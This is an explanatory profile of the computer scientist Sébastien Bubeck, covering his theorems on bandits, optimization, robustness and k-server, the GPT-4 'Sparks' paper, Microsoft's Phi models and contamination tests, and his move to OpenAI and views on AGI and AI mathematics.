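# Sébastien Bubeck: his research at Microsoft, his 2024 move to OpenAI and his views on AGI and AI mathematics

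## Bubeck's early career and his theorems

Sébastien Bubeck, born in 1985, is a French-American computer scientist who spent about the first fifteen years of his career proving theorems about machine learning, then turned to studying and building large AI systems. He now leads the mathematics team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Most people outside his field first heard of him in 2023, when he and colleagues at Microsoft reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4, a language model. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary.

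Bubeck's claims about AI carry weight partly because he is a mathematician judging how well AI does mathematics. He has also made most of them while working for companies that sell AI, which is a reason to examine the evidence for each one closely. His theorems are easier to assess, since anyone with the training can check a proof.

Bubeck studied at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, near Paris, and did his doctorate in Lille from 2007 to 2010, at the computer science institute INRIA. Canal-U's *Sébastien Bubeck* lists the degree as a doctorate in mathematics. According to the CV in Microsoft Research's *Research Activities*, he then spent a year as a postdoc in Barcelona and was an assistant professor at Princeton from 2011 to 2014. Some short biographies add a research post at Berkeley. The CV lists only autumn 2013 there, as a visiting scientist at the Simons Institute while he was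 at Princeton. He joined the Theory Group at Microsoft Research in Redmond in 2014 and later led its Machine Learning Foundations group. The Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck* gives his later Microsoft titles as vice president, AI, and distinguished scientist.

### Bandits and regret

His first well-known result concerns the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", old American slang for a slot machine. A gambler has n coins to play, one at a time, on K slot machines, and doesn't know which pays best. Playing the machine that has done well so far uses up coins that could have tested whether another is better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to clinical trials, where the machines are treatments and the coins are patients. Websites face much the same problem when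 choosing which advertisement to show the next visitor.

The usual score is regret, the gap between what the player earned and what the best single machine would have paid if played every time:

R = (total from the best fixed arm over n rounds) − (total the player collected)

If the best machine would have paid 6,000 and the player took home 5,700, the regret is 300. In the hard version of the problem, the casino owner can set every payoff to any value between 0 and 1. A player who follows a fixed, predictable rule can then suffer regret of at least n/2 over n plays, so the player has to randomize.

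Exp3, the standard strategy, keeps a running estimate of the total reward each arm would have given. The player sees only the reward from the arm just played and divides it by the probability of choosing that arm, so a reward of 0.5 from an arm with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as 5. This makes the estimates correct on average. The player then draws the next arm at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the estimated totals.

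Auer and colleagues had proved in 1995 that the expected regret of Exp3 never exceeds 2.7√(nK log K), and that no strategy can guarantee less than √(nK)/20. The two bounds differ by a factor that grows with the number of arms, and for fourteen years nobody knew whether the upper bound could be lowered or the lower bound raised. In 2009 *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, by Audibert and Bubeck, lowered the upper bound to order √(nK). They replaced the exponential in Exp3 with other functions, chiefly a power function, so that the probability of choosing a poor-looking arm shrinks more slowly. The paper won the best student paper award at COLT, the main conference on learning theory.

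With n = 10,000 rounds and K = 10 arms, √(nK) is about 316 and √(nK log K) about 480, before constants are included. The best constant in the 2009 paper was 15, which gives a guarantee of about 4,700, compared with roughly 1,300 from the older formula. With those constants, the new bound is lower only when there are more than about 25 trillion arms. Later work cut the constant sharply, but the 2009 paper had already established the correct rate, which was the open question for theorists.

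Audibert and Bubeck also treated the case where each machine pays out at random from a fixed distribution. Their strategy, MOSS, scores each machine by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for having been played few times, and drops the bonus once the machine has been played n/K times (1,000 in the example). Its worst-case regret is again of order √(nK), while the best known bound for the popular UCB1 strategy had an extra factor of √(log n). They noted that UCB1 has the better bound if the gaps between the machines' average payoffs stay fixed and play goes on long enough.

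### Gradient descent and the step size

Training a neural network means looking for parameter values that make some measure of error small, and the basic tool is gradient descent: compute the slope at the current point, move downhill, repeat. Bubeck set out the theory in *Convex Optimization* (2014), a textbook that appeared in print in 2015. Each iteration replaces the current point x by

x − η∇f(x)

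where ∇f(x) is the slope of the function f at x, and η is the step size, which controls how far the method moves.

The book deals mainly with convex functions, such as a bowl-shaped curve, whose graphs never rise above the line segment joining any two of their points. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that uses only the slope at its current point can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest.

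The largest safe step size depends on the smoothness constant L, which limits how fast the slope can change. The slopes at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. (Bubeck writes β, but L is more common.) For example, f(x) = 2x² has slope 4x, so L = 4. Starting at x = 1, a step size of 1/L = 0.25 lands exactly on the minimum at 0. With a step size of 0.4, the method overshoots to −0.6, then moves to 0.36, and gradually converges to 0. With 0.6, it moves to −1.4, then to 1.96, and keeps getting farther from 0. For this function, the method converges only if the step size is below 2/L = 0.5.

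Bubeck proves that for any convex function with smoothness constant L, gradient descent with a step size of 1/L has an error of at most 2LD²/(t − 1) after t steps, where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand steps when L is bounded and a million without a bound on L. Neither error bound includes the number of dimensions, which makes such methods attractive for problems with millions or billions of parameters.

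Neural networks, however, are not convex in their parameters, and Bubeck says at the start of the book that he leaves non-convex problems out. The theorems explain why gradient descent behaves well in a clean setting. They don't guarantee that it will in a real training run. (In 2025 a question about which step sizes are safe, measured in units of 1/L, became his test of GPT-5 as a mathematician.)

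### The law of robustness

Bubeck's best-known theorem about neural networks grew out of research into how small changes to an input can cause errors. A network that correctly labels a picture of a giraffe may misidentify it as a gerbil after a change too slight for a person to notice. In 2019, Bubeck and colleagues were trying to prove theorems about such failures. He told Quanta Magazine that "scale imposed itself on us" during that work (*Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*, 2022).

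Scale was a puzzle of its own. Fitting n data points should take about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns, yet practitioners routinely built networks with many more parameters than training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offered a partial explanation, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Fitting n noisy points takes about n parameters, but fitting them *smoothly* takes about nd, where d is the number of dimensions of each input (for an image, the number of pixels). In symbols, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

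Lip(f) ≳ √(nd/p)

Here p is the number of parameters, and Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of the fitted function f, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. The L of the previous section instead limits how fast the *slope* changes. When p = n, the bound is √d, so the function must be steep somewhere. The bound falls to a constant only when p reaches about nd.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

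- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them makes only a controlled change in the function.
- The labels contain real noise, and the network fits the training data to below that noise level. It has, in other words, memorized some of the randomness.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry: any function of limited steepness takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere behave this way, and so do Gaussian data. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.

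The proof starts with a single function, chosen before the data is seen, and labels that are coin flips, +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is nearly constant on the inputs, so it is very unlikely to match the labels. Its chance of fitting all n points is at most about exp(−nd/Lip(f)²). A family with p parameters contains, in effect, about exp(p) different functions. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/Lip(f)², and rearranging gives the law. The bound is essentially the best possible, because Bubeck and Sellke give a smooth function that fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters.

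Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to MNIST, a standard collection of n = 60,000 handwritten digits with d = 784 pixels each. Taken literally, the law requires nd, or about 47 million, parameters. With only 60,000, the bound on steepness would be √784 = 28. But images of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so they guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement to roughly one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under deliberate small perturbations had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The jump alone is closer to the classical rule of one parameter per data point, which gives 60,000, than to the law's figure. Bubeck and Sellke instead considered the whole range from 200,000 to three million, which overlaps the law's prediction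 and lies entirely above the classical one. They called the comparison "highly speculative" but extended it to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the day had between 100 million and a billion.

Under its assumptions, the law makes size necessary for robustness but not sufficient. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on one simple type of network that stays fragile however large it gets. The law also relies heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. Peter notes that when Wu, Huang and Zhang allowed arbitrary bounded data, the bound they could prove fell to √(n/p), without the factor d that had made the original result surprising. Bubeck and Sellke themselves point out that the conclusion doesn't apply to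 a network whose training stops before it starts fitting noise.

The law also does not bear directly on whether larger language models reason better. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that robustness "seems like a prerequisite to generalization," meaning good performance on examples outside the training data. This is a reasonable hunch, but he and Sellke did not prove it, and their paper lists the relation between robustness and generalization as an open problem.

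The result has held up well mathematically. Peter extends it to data with heavier tails and to samples that depend on one another. The work grew from a conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size. Peter reports that Shmalo proved this original conjecture in July 2026 for a broad class of networks, up to a logarithmic factor.

### The k-server conjecture

In 2022 Bubeck helped to overturn a belief that many specialists had held for decades. It concerned a problem that can be described with k repair vans in a city. Calls come in one at a time, and the dispatcher must send a van to each before hearing the next, while trying to keep the total distance driven short. Computer scientists judge a dispatching rule by its competitive ratio, which is how many times as far the vans drive, in the worst case, as they would under the best plan made with all the calls known in advance.

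In the k-server problem, a dispatcher must send one of k vans to each request as it arrives, without knowing the later requests. The randomized k-server conjecture held that, on any map, a dispatcher who may make random choices can keep the expected distance driven within a factor of order log k of the shortest possible. In *The Randomized k-Server Conjecture Is False!*, Bubeck, Coester and Rabani (2022) constructed maps on which no rule can guarantee a factor better than order (log k)². For a million vans, ignoring constants, that factor is about 191 rather than 14.

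Their maps have k + 1 locations, so one is always empty, and it is simpler to follow the empty spot than the vans. A call at the empty spot forces it to move. The map is a ring with two routes between opposite points, and each link of the ring is a smaller copy of the whole map. Along the middle stretch, an adversary repeatedly tosses a coin to choose which route to call from, which forces the empty spot forward if it is on that route. After many tosses, one route has by chance received fewer calls, by about the square root of the number of tosses. The adversary then drives the empty spot to the far end along that route. A planner with hindsight would have chosen it from the start, but the dispatcher could not have known to do so. Each level of nesting raises the ratio from C to about C + √C, so w levels bring it to order w². The number of points in the map is exponential in w, so w is of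 order log k and the ratio is of order (log k)².

The paper shared a best paper award at STOC, a leading theory conference, in 2023. Under an older conjecture, the best ratio for dispatchers who make no random choices is exactly k on every map with more than k points. Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński proved it in *The k-server conjecture is true* (2026). For the randomized problem, *The Harmonic Online k-Server Algorithm Is Poly(k)-Competitive* (2026) lists a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2026, "Squared-logarithmic randomized k-server on arbitrary metrics." Its title suggests that it completes the answer by showing that (log k)² is also enough on every map.

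### What a theorem leaves to experiment

Results like these apply even to cases that nobody has tried. No bandit strategy, including those not yet invented, can beat the √(nK) rate, and no engineering can help a small network overcome the limit set by the law of robustness while the law's assumptions hold. Determining whether they hold for a given set of photographs requires estimating the noise and the effective dimension, and the MNIST comparison shows how rough such estimates can be.

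Proving what a particular trained network can do is harder still, because the answer depends on the training data and on where gradient descent ends up in a non-convex landscape. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns which functions a network of a given size can represent, and they left the behavior of the learning process to future work. Bubeck could not have used any of his theorems to predict whether GPT-4 would write a working program or solve an unfamiliar puzzle. He had to test it, and this turn to experiment led to the Sparks paper and the Phi models, Microsoft's family of small language models.

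## The Microsoft experiments: testing GPT-4 and building the Phi models

OpenAI let researchers at Microsoft, its largest investor, test GPT-4 while the model was still under development. In March 2023, Bubeck and thirteen colleagues published their findings in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 150 pages that consists largely of prompts and the model's answers. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

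Bubeck and his colleagues used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994: a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They used "AGI" to mean a system with these abilities at or above human level. They said they were not claiming that GPT-4 could do everything a person can, or that it had its own goals. It arguably could not learn from experience at all, because it stopped learning when its training ended.

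Critics called this definition too loose to support the paper's title. In its closing discussion, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes the definition as vague and incomplete, with no way to measure or compare the abilities it lists, but defends it as a starting point. Because the definition sets no threshold, readers cannot tell what result would have counted against the paper's claim.

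The team made up unusual tasks for GPT-4, varied them and watched how it responded, an approach they thought closer to psychology than to machine learning. They had two reasons for not relying on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers normally use to score models. They didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume it included every public benchmark, or something close, a problem known as contamination. And much of what impressed them, such as writing a working graphical interface, has no single right answer to score.

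### A unicorn, a coding test and a sum

The best-known task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams by typing coordinates and shapes. Hardly anyone draws animals this way, and the version of GPT-4 that the team used could handle only text. It wrote code for a crude but recognizable unicorn. The team then removed the lines for the horn from a copy of the code and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It added the horn in the right place, which required identifying the head from the code.

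This is decent evidence that the model could connect the names of body parts with positions on a page. But it is one drawing, judged by eye, and nobody outside OpenAI could search the training data for similar code. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the test on the same model. Over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining GPT-4, the team asked for the unicorn three times and got a better one each time. Bubeck said in a talk at MIT that the drawings got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety. Anyone who typed the same request into the public GPT-4 was therefore testing a different system. The team had given readers fair warning that particular answers might change, but readers still couldn't check the original results.

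The team also tested GPT-4's programming on 100 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. The problems were posted after October 8, 2022, later than most of GPT-4's training data. The model solved 38% on the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users, and 53% when allowed five attempts. On the hard problems, its first attempts succeeded only about one time in ten. This test is more persuasive than the unicorn because the problems were new, a computer marked the answers, and the results could be compared with a human score.

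GPT-4 did much worse at simple arithmetic. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 88 instead of 92. It got 58% of 100 random problems of this form right when the numbers were single digits, and none right when they were between 99 and 199. When the team told it to write down every intermediate step before answering, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" attributes these errors to the way a language model writes, one token (a word or part of a word) after another, with no chance to go back. If the answer comes first, the model has to produce it before doing the working. Writing out the steps first fixes this for a sum, but it helps less when the beginning has to anticipate the end, as in a poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order. GPT-4 wrote a good first line for such a poem, but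 the reversed version at the end was gibberish.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also listed other limits of GPT-4, which stated invented facts with confidence, had no long-term memory, and could change its answer when a question was reworded slightly. The paper acknowledged that it described what the model did without explaining how.

A harder problem for the paper is that readers see only the conversations that Bubeck and his co-authors chose to print, and for most of them there is no count of how often the same request failed. The LeetCode and arithmetic tests are exceptions. Bubeck and his co-authors conceded in the introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet rigorous scientific standards, but they thought it was a necessary first step. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the paper in The New York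 Times in May 2023, saying that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches." By then Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?* (2023) that outsiders could not test the claims properly because they had no access to the model's training data or design.

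Microsoft's stake is a reason to discount the paper's title and choice of examples. It doesn't explain away the results on the 100 LeetCode problems, and a sales pitch would probably have left out the arithmetic failures. The individual observations have held up better than the label, and whether the label fits still depends on which definition of AGI one accepts.

### Teaching a small model from textbooks

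Bubeck had studied GPT-4 as a finished model, without knowing its training data. For Phi, he and his colleagues chose the data themselves and scored the results on the kind of benchmark he had distrusted in the Sparks paper. His law of robustness had given one reason for networks to be large, and he now wanted to know how small a useful one could be.

In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues began with public Python code from The Stack, a collection of open-source programs, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The two sources held more than 35 million files and 35 billion tokens. Much of this code teaches a beginner very little, because some files make no sense without others and many just define constants or arrange buttons on a screen.

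The team, which included Bubeck, had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. They used the ratings to train a classifier, a much simpler program, to judge the rest. About 6 billion tokens remained after filtering. In a trial with small models of 350 million parameters, filtering alone raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems in which a model must complete a Python function. The higher score also took well under half as many training steps.

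The team then used synthetic data, meaning training text written by another AI model. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. A language model asked for many textbooks writes nearly the same one each time, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, totaling about 180 million tokens. To vary these, the team put constraints on the function names.

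The resulting model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters. Training covered the filtered code and the textbooks about eight times, or just over 50 billion tokens in total, and took under four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. That comes to 770 hours of chip time, not counting the computing used to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model then scored 29% on HumanEval. Seven more hours of training on the exercises brought it to 50.6%. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, scored 33.6%, or 40.8% with a more helpful prompt. GPT-3.5, which had generated the textbooks, scored 47%, and GPT-4 scored 67%.

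After the last stage, phi-1 could also write small programs with Pygame and Tkinter, two Python libraries that the exercises didn't cover. But the exercises had the same format as HumanEval, a description followed by a function to complete, and phi-1's HumanEval score jumped after it trained on them. It is therefore unclear whether the model had learned to program or to pass that test.

To address this worry, Gunasekar and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the exercises and the test, and found four, all coincidences. They then deleted up to 354,000 exercises that resembled a HumanEval problem and retrained the model. Its score fell to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% they measured for StarCoder with the helpful prompt.

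By the broadest measure of similarity, 48 of the 164 test problems had no close match among the exercises. On those, phi-1 solved 29.2%, the retrained model 27.1% and StarCoder 31.2%. So phi-1's lead came from problems that resembled its exercises. On the others it roughly matched StarCoder, a model twelve times its size, which is an achievement but a smaller one than its overall score suggests.

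A second check supports the same conclusion. Colleagues who had not seen the exercises wrote 50 deliberately odd problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues called phi-1's score "significantly higher", but a one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to justify that description. They also withheld some details of how they generated the synthetic data, for commercial reasons, so outsiders could test the model but not fully reproduce it.

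### From phi-1.5 to Phi-4

The later models applied the idea to general knowledge and reasoning. They also grew, and their training data grew much faster.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | about 50 billion |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion |
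| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion |

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) describe phi-1.5 in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. To train it, they picked 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like writing on science, daily life and how people think. Training took 1,500 hours of chip time, against more than 80,000 for Llama-7B, a Meta model with over five times as many parameters. Phi-1.5 solved 40.2% of the problems in GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, by writing short programs. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved 14.6%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from dozens of subjects, phi-1.5 scored 37.6%, below the Llama 2 model's 45.3%.

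Li and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on only filtered web pages and code, and it solved fewer than 3% of the GSM8k problems. This is good evidence that the synthetic text raised the score, but it doesn't show whether the text taught arithmetic in general or something closer to the benchmark. Rylan Schaeffer, then a doctoral student at Stanford, joked about the second possibility that same month. His parody *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023) reported perfect scores for a tiny model trained on the benchmarks themselves.

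By 2024 Microsoft was aiming for a model that could run on a phone. Phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU, according to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), which compared its overall performance with that of GPT-3.5. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 78%.

Bubeck had left for OpenAI by the time Phi-4 came out, but he is a co-author of its technical report. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 kinds of synthetic data, which supplied 40% of the training tokens. For one kind, the researchers collected questions from websites and had a model answer each of them several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. They kept the rest and used the most common answer as the solution.

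They also found that a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data beat the comparable Phi-3 model on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. They therefore trained Phi-4 on ordinary web pages as well.

Abdin and colleagues used a new method in Phi-4's later training. They stopped a solution partway, had the model finish it many times, and counted how many of the endings were correct. Where a single token sharply changed the chance of a correct answer, they trained the model to prefer the better choice. After this stage, Phi-4's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 47.3% to 53.6%.

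Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA and 80.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o, the larger OpenAI model that had helped generate its training data, scored 50.6% and 74.6%, so Phi-4 had done more than copy GPT-4o, at least on these subjects. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0 against GPT-4o's 39.4, partly because the team had trained it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. It also had trouble following detailed instructions and could still rank 9.9 below 9.11.

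### Fresh problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI ran the most careful outside test of the contamination charge, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k. A model that had learned to do arithmetic should do equally well on both sets, while one that had partly memorized GSM8k should do worse on GSM1k.

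This works only if the new problems are no harder. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, also did about equally well on both sets.

The Phi models did worse on the new problems, as did several other families. In the table, "4k" and "128k" mark versions that accept shorter and longer inputs. A negative number means the model did better on the new problems.

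| Model | New problems solved | Drop from GSM8k, standard prompt (points) | Drop, alternative prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |

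The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8k's own training problems, while the alternative uses examples from elsewhere. Changing the prompt moves some of the gaps by several points, so the figure for any single model is unreliable. The pattern across the Phi family is stronger evidence. Even so, phi-2 solved half of a set of problems it could not have seen, not far behind a Llama model with more than 25 times as many parameters. This suggests that most of its ability was real, although its benchmark score was a few points too high.

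Leaked test questions are only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to show larger drops, but the link was moderate and had clear exceptions. They suggested that developers might also collect training data similar to a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Either would inflate a score even if the training data contained no test questions. The first seems especially relevant to Phi, whose makers set out to write exercises for the skills that benchmarks measure.

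The team responded to the charge in several ways with Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues improved the software that removes test questions from the training data. They conceded that such software can miss reworded questions, which leaves "some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization." So they also tested the model on the American high-school mathematics contests of November 2024, which were held after they had collected all their data. They looked at the results only after fixing the settings for the final training run. Averaged over 100 runs, Phi-4 outscored much larger models, though not the new reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering. This result is strong evidence against the charge for competition mathematics.

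Phi-4 did less well on PhiBench, the team's other new test. The team wrote the questions itself, and the tasks include finding errors in proofs and debugging code. Phi-4 scored 56.2 and GPT-4o scored 72.4, although Phi-4 had led on GPQA and MATH. PhiBench covers different skills, so the reversal doesn't prove that Phi-4's scores on the public tests were inflated. But the team had used PhiBench to guide its choices while building Phi-4, which should, if anything, have raised the model's score.

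### Phi in 2026

These scores are now out of date, and Microsoft has started to replace Phi in its own products. However, it kept adding models to the family after Bubeck left. Microsoft's *One year of Phi* introduced three reasoning models in April 2025, and Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which also handles images, followed in 2026. According to VentureBeat, that model trained on about 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images, a fifth as much data as its competitors used.

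In November 2026, *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) set out the company's plan to replace Phi Silica, the small model built into Windows, with a new one called Aion Instruct. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Aion, which has 2.3 billion parameters, has already replaced Phi-4-mini in the Edge browser, and that Microsoft describes the new model as smaller and faster, with comparable quality on everyday tasks.

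## The move to OpenAI and Bubeck's statements on AGI and reasoning models

On October 14, 2024, Microsoft confirmed that Bubeck, a vice president in charge of its work on small language models, was leaving for OpenAI after ten years. Microsoft said he was going "to further his work toward developing AGI", according to Srinivasaragavan (2024), in *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI*. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted by Bass, 2024, in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI*). This definition concerns performance at paid work, while the test in the Sparks paper concerned mental abilities such as reasoning and planning.

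Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor as well as its rival. It sold products built on OpenAI's models, so it could still gain from Bubeck's work there. Microsoft said in a statement that it looked forward to "continuing our relationship" through him.

OpenAI had been losing senior staff. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, announced on September 25 that she was leaving (Brice, 2024). Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president for research, announced their departures the same month. Two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, had left earlier in the year to start their own companies. John Schulman, another co-founder, and Jan Leike had gone to Anthropic, a competitor.

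Neither company announced what job Bubeck would do. heise's *AI researcher switches from Microsoft to OpenAI* guessed that he would keep working on small models, calling this "logical" because OpenAI was somewhat behind in that area. His public work since then has mostly been about mathematics. The Computer History Museum lists him only as a member of technical staff. By September 2026, Loupia's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* (2026) was describing him as the head of OpenAI's mathematical research.

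Microsoft said that most of his Phi collaborators would stay and continue developing the models. Two of his Microsoft co-authors, Ronen Eldan and Yin Tat Lee, were affiliated with OpenAI by November 2025.

### Two debates

In 2024 Bubeck took part in a debate at the Simons Institute in Berkeley on whether scaling language models could settle major open conjectures in mathematics. Scaling means training the same kind of model with more parameters, data and computing power. In April 2026, on the OpenAI podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, he recalled that about 80% of the audience said at the start that settling such conjectures this way was impossible, and that the room was split roughly evenly by the end.

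Bubeck said on the podcast that the doubters had been "just so wrong in hindsight", because models began to do research-level mathematics about eight months later. He also said that the debate had asked the wrong question, that OpenAI had not relied on scaling alone, and that he could not trace the improvement to any single cause. These remarks weaken his criticism of the doubters, because someone who voted no on the grounds that a bigger GPT-4 wouldn't be enough may have been right about that, even though AI later solved open problems by other means.

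AI has now solved major open problems in mathematics. A few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten of them, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in his blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see one of the ten solved in his lifetime. OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-created mathematics in October 2026, Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

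Bubeck's second debate, held at the Computer History Museum in California on March 25, 2025, was about whether large language models understand language. His opponent was Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021, she and her co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean. The museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarizes both sides' arguments.

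Bender argued that people understand language by using much more than words, including the situation and cues from the speaker. A language model trains only on the form of words. She said that when its output makes sense to us, it is because we interpret it. She also held that anyone who makes the extraordinary claim that a system understands needs extraordinary evidence and must not hide data that would help to check it. Without that data, a good answer may show only how closely the system models its training text.

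Her demand for open data applies directly to the Sparks paper, and Bubeck did not meet it. He said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that benchmarks can't establish it, so people have to judge by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go. He then proposed asking instead whether the chatbot had helped its user understand more. But a good textbook also does this, though nobody thinks it understands its subject.

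The mathematical results since then weaken one of Bender's arguments. A model that proves an open problem has done more than reproduce its sources, because its training data contains no finished proof to copy. The results have less bearing on her argument about meaning, because the validity of a formal proof depends on its form, and a simple program can check one without understanding it.

Bubeck said only that reaching AGI was plausible. Bender objected to people talking as though its arrival were certain. They also discussed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that some people treat as a measure of AGI. Bender said that any benchmark is a selection, with a "whole wide world" outside it, and Bubeck partly agreed. He also agreed that treating chatbots as people is a bad idea, and said he disliked the term "AI" because language models are intelligent in a different way from humans.

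Bender and Bubeck disagreed about what to do with the technology. Bender urged schools, hospitals and courts to refuse synthetic text, which she considers worse than nothing in systems already under strain. Bubeck advised people to try the tools and decide for themselves. He said nobody knew how far AI would go, and when discussing whether the models understand, he ended by calling them both parrot and spark.

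Others shared Bender's suspicion of the industry's claims. Three days later, Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many AI researchers regarded talk of imminent superhuman machines as marketing spin.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, a month before Bubeck's move. GPT-4 normally started on its answer at once, but it did arithmetic much better when the Sparks team told it to write out its steps first. A reasoning model writes out steps without being told, sometimes for many pages, before it answers.

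It learns to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model learns useful habits, such as checking an intermediate result or dropping an approach that isn't working. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT‑5 as a single system that replies quickly to some requests and thinks longer about others.

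Bubeck spoke at the launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to the transcript on Coconote, he said that OpenAI had used o3, an earlier reasoning model, to write a "synthetic curriculum" for the new one. He stressed that the aim was data "shaped in a way to teach", not just more data. OpenAI was thus applying the idea behind Phi to its flagship model, so heise's guess about his role was wrong about the size of the models.

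He also said that this practice "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which each generation of models does more to improve the training data for the next. Phi-4's wins over GPT-4o, which had helped write Phi-4's training data, give the idea some support. But Bubeck gave no figure for how much o3's material had improved GPT-5, and people still designed and ran the process he described.

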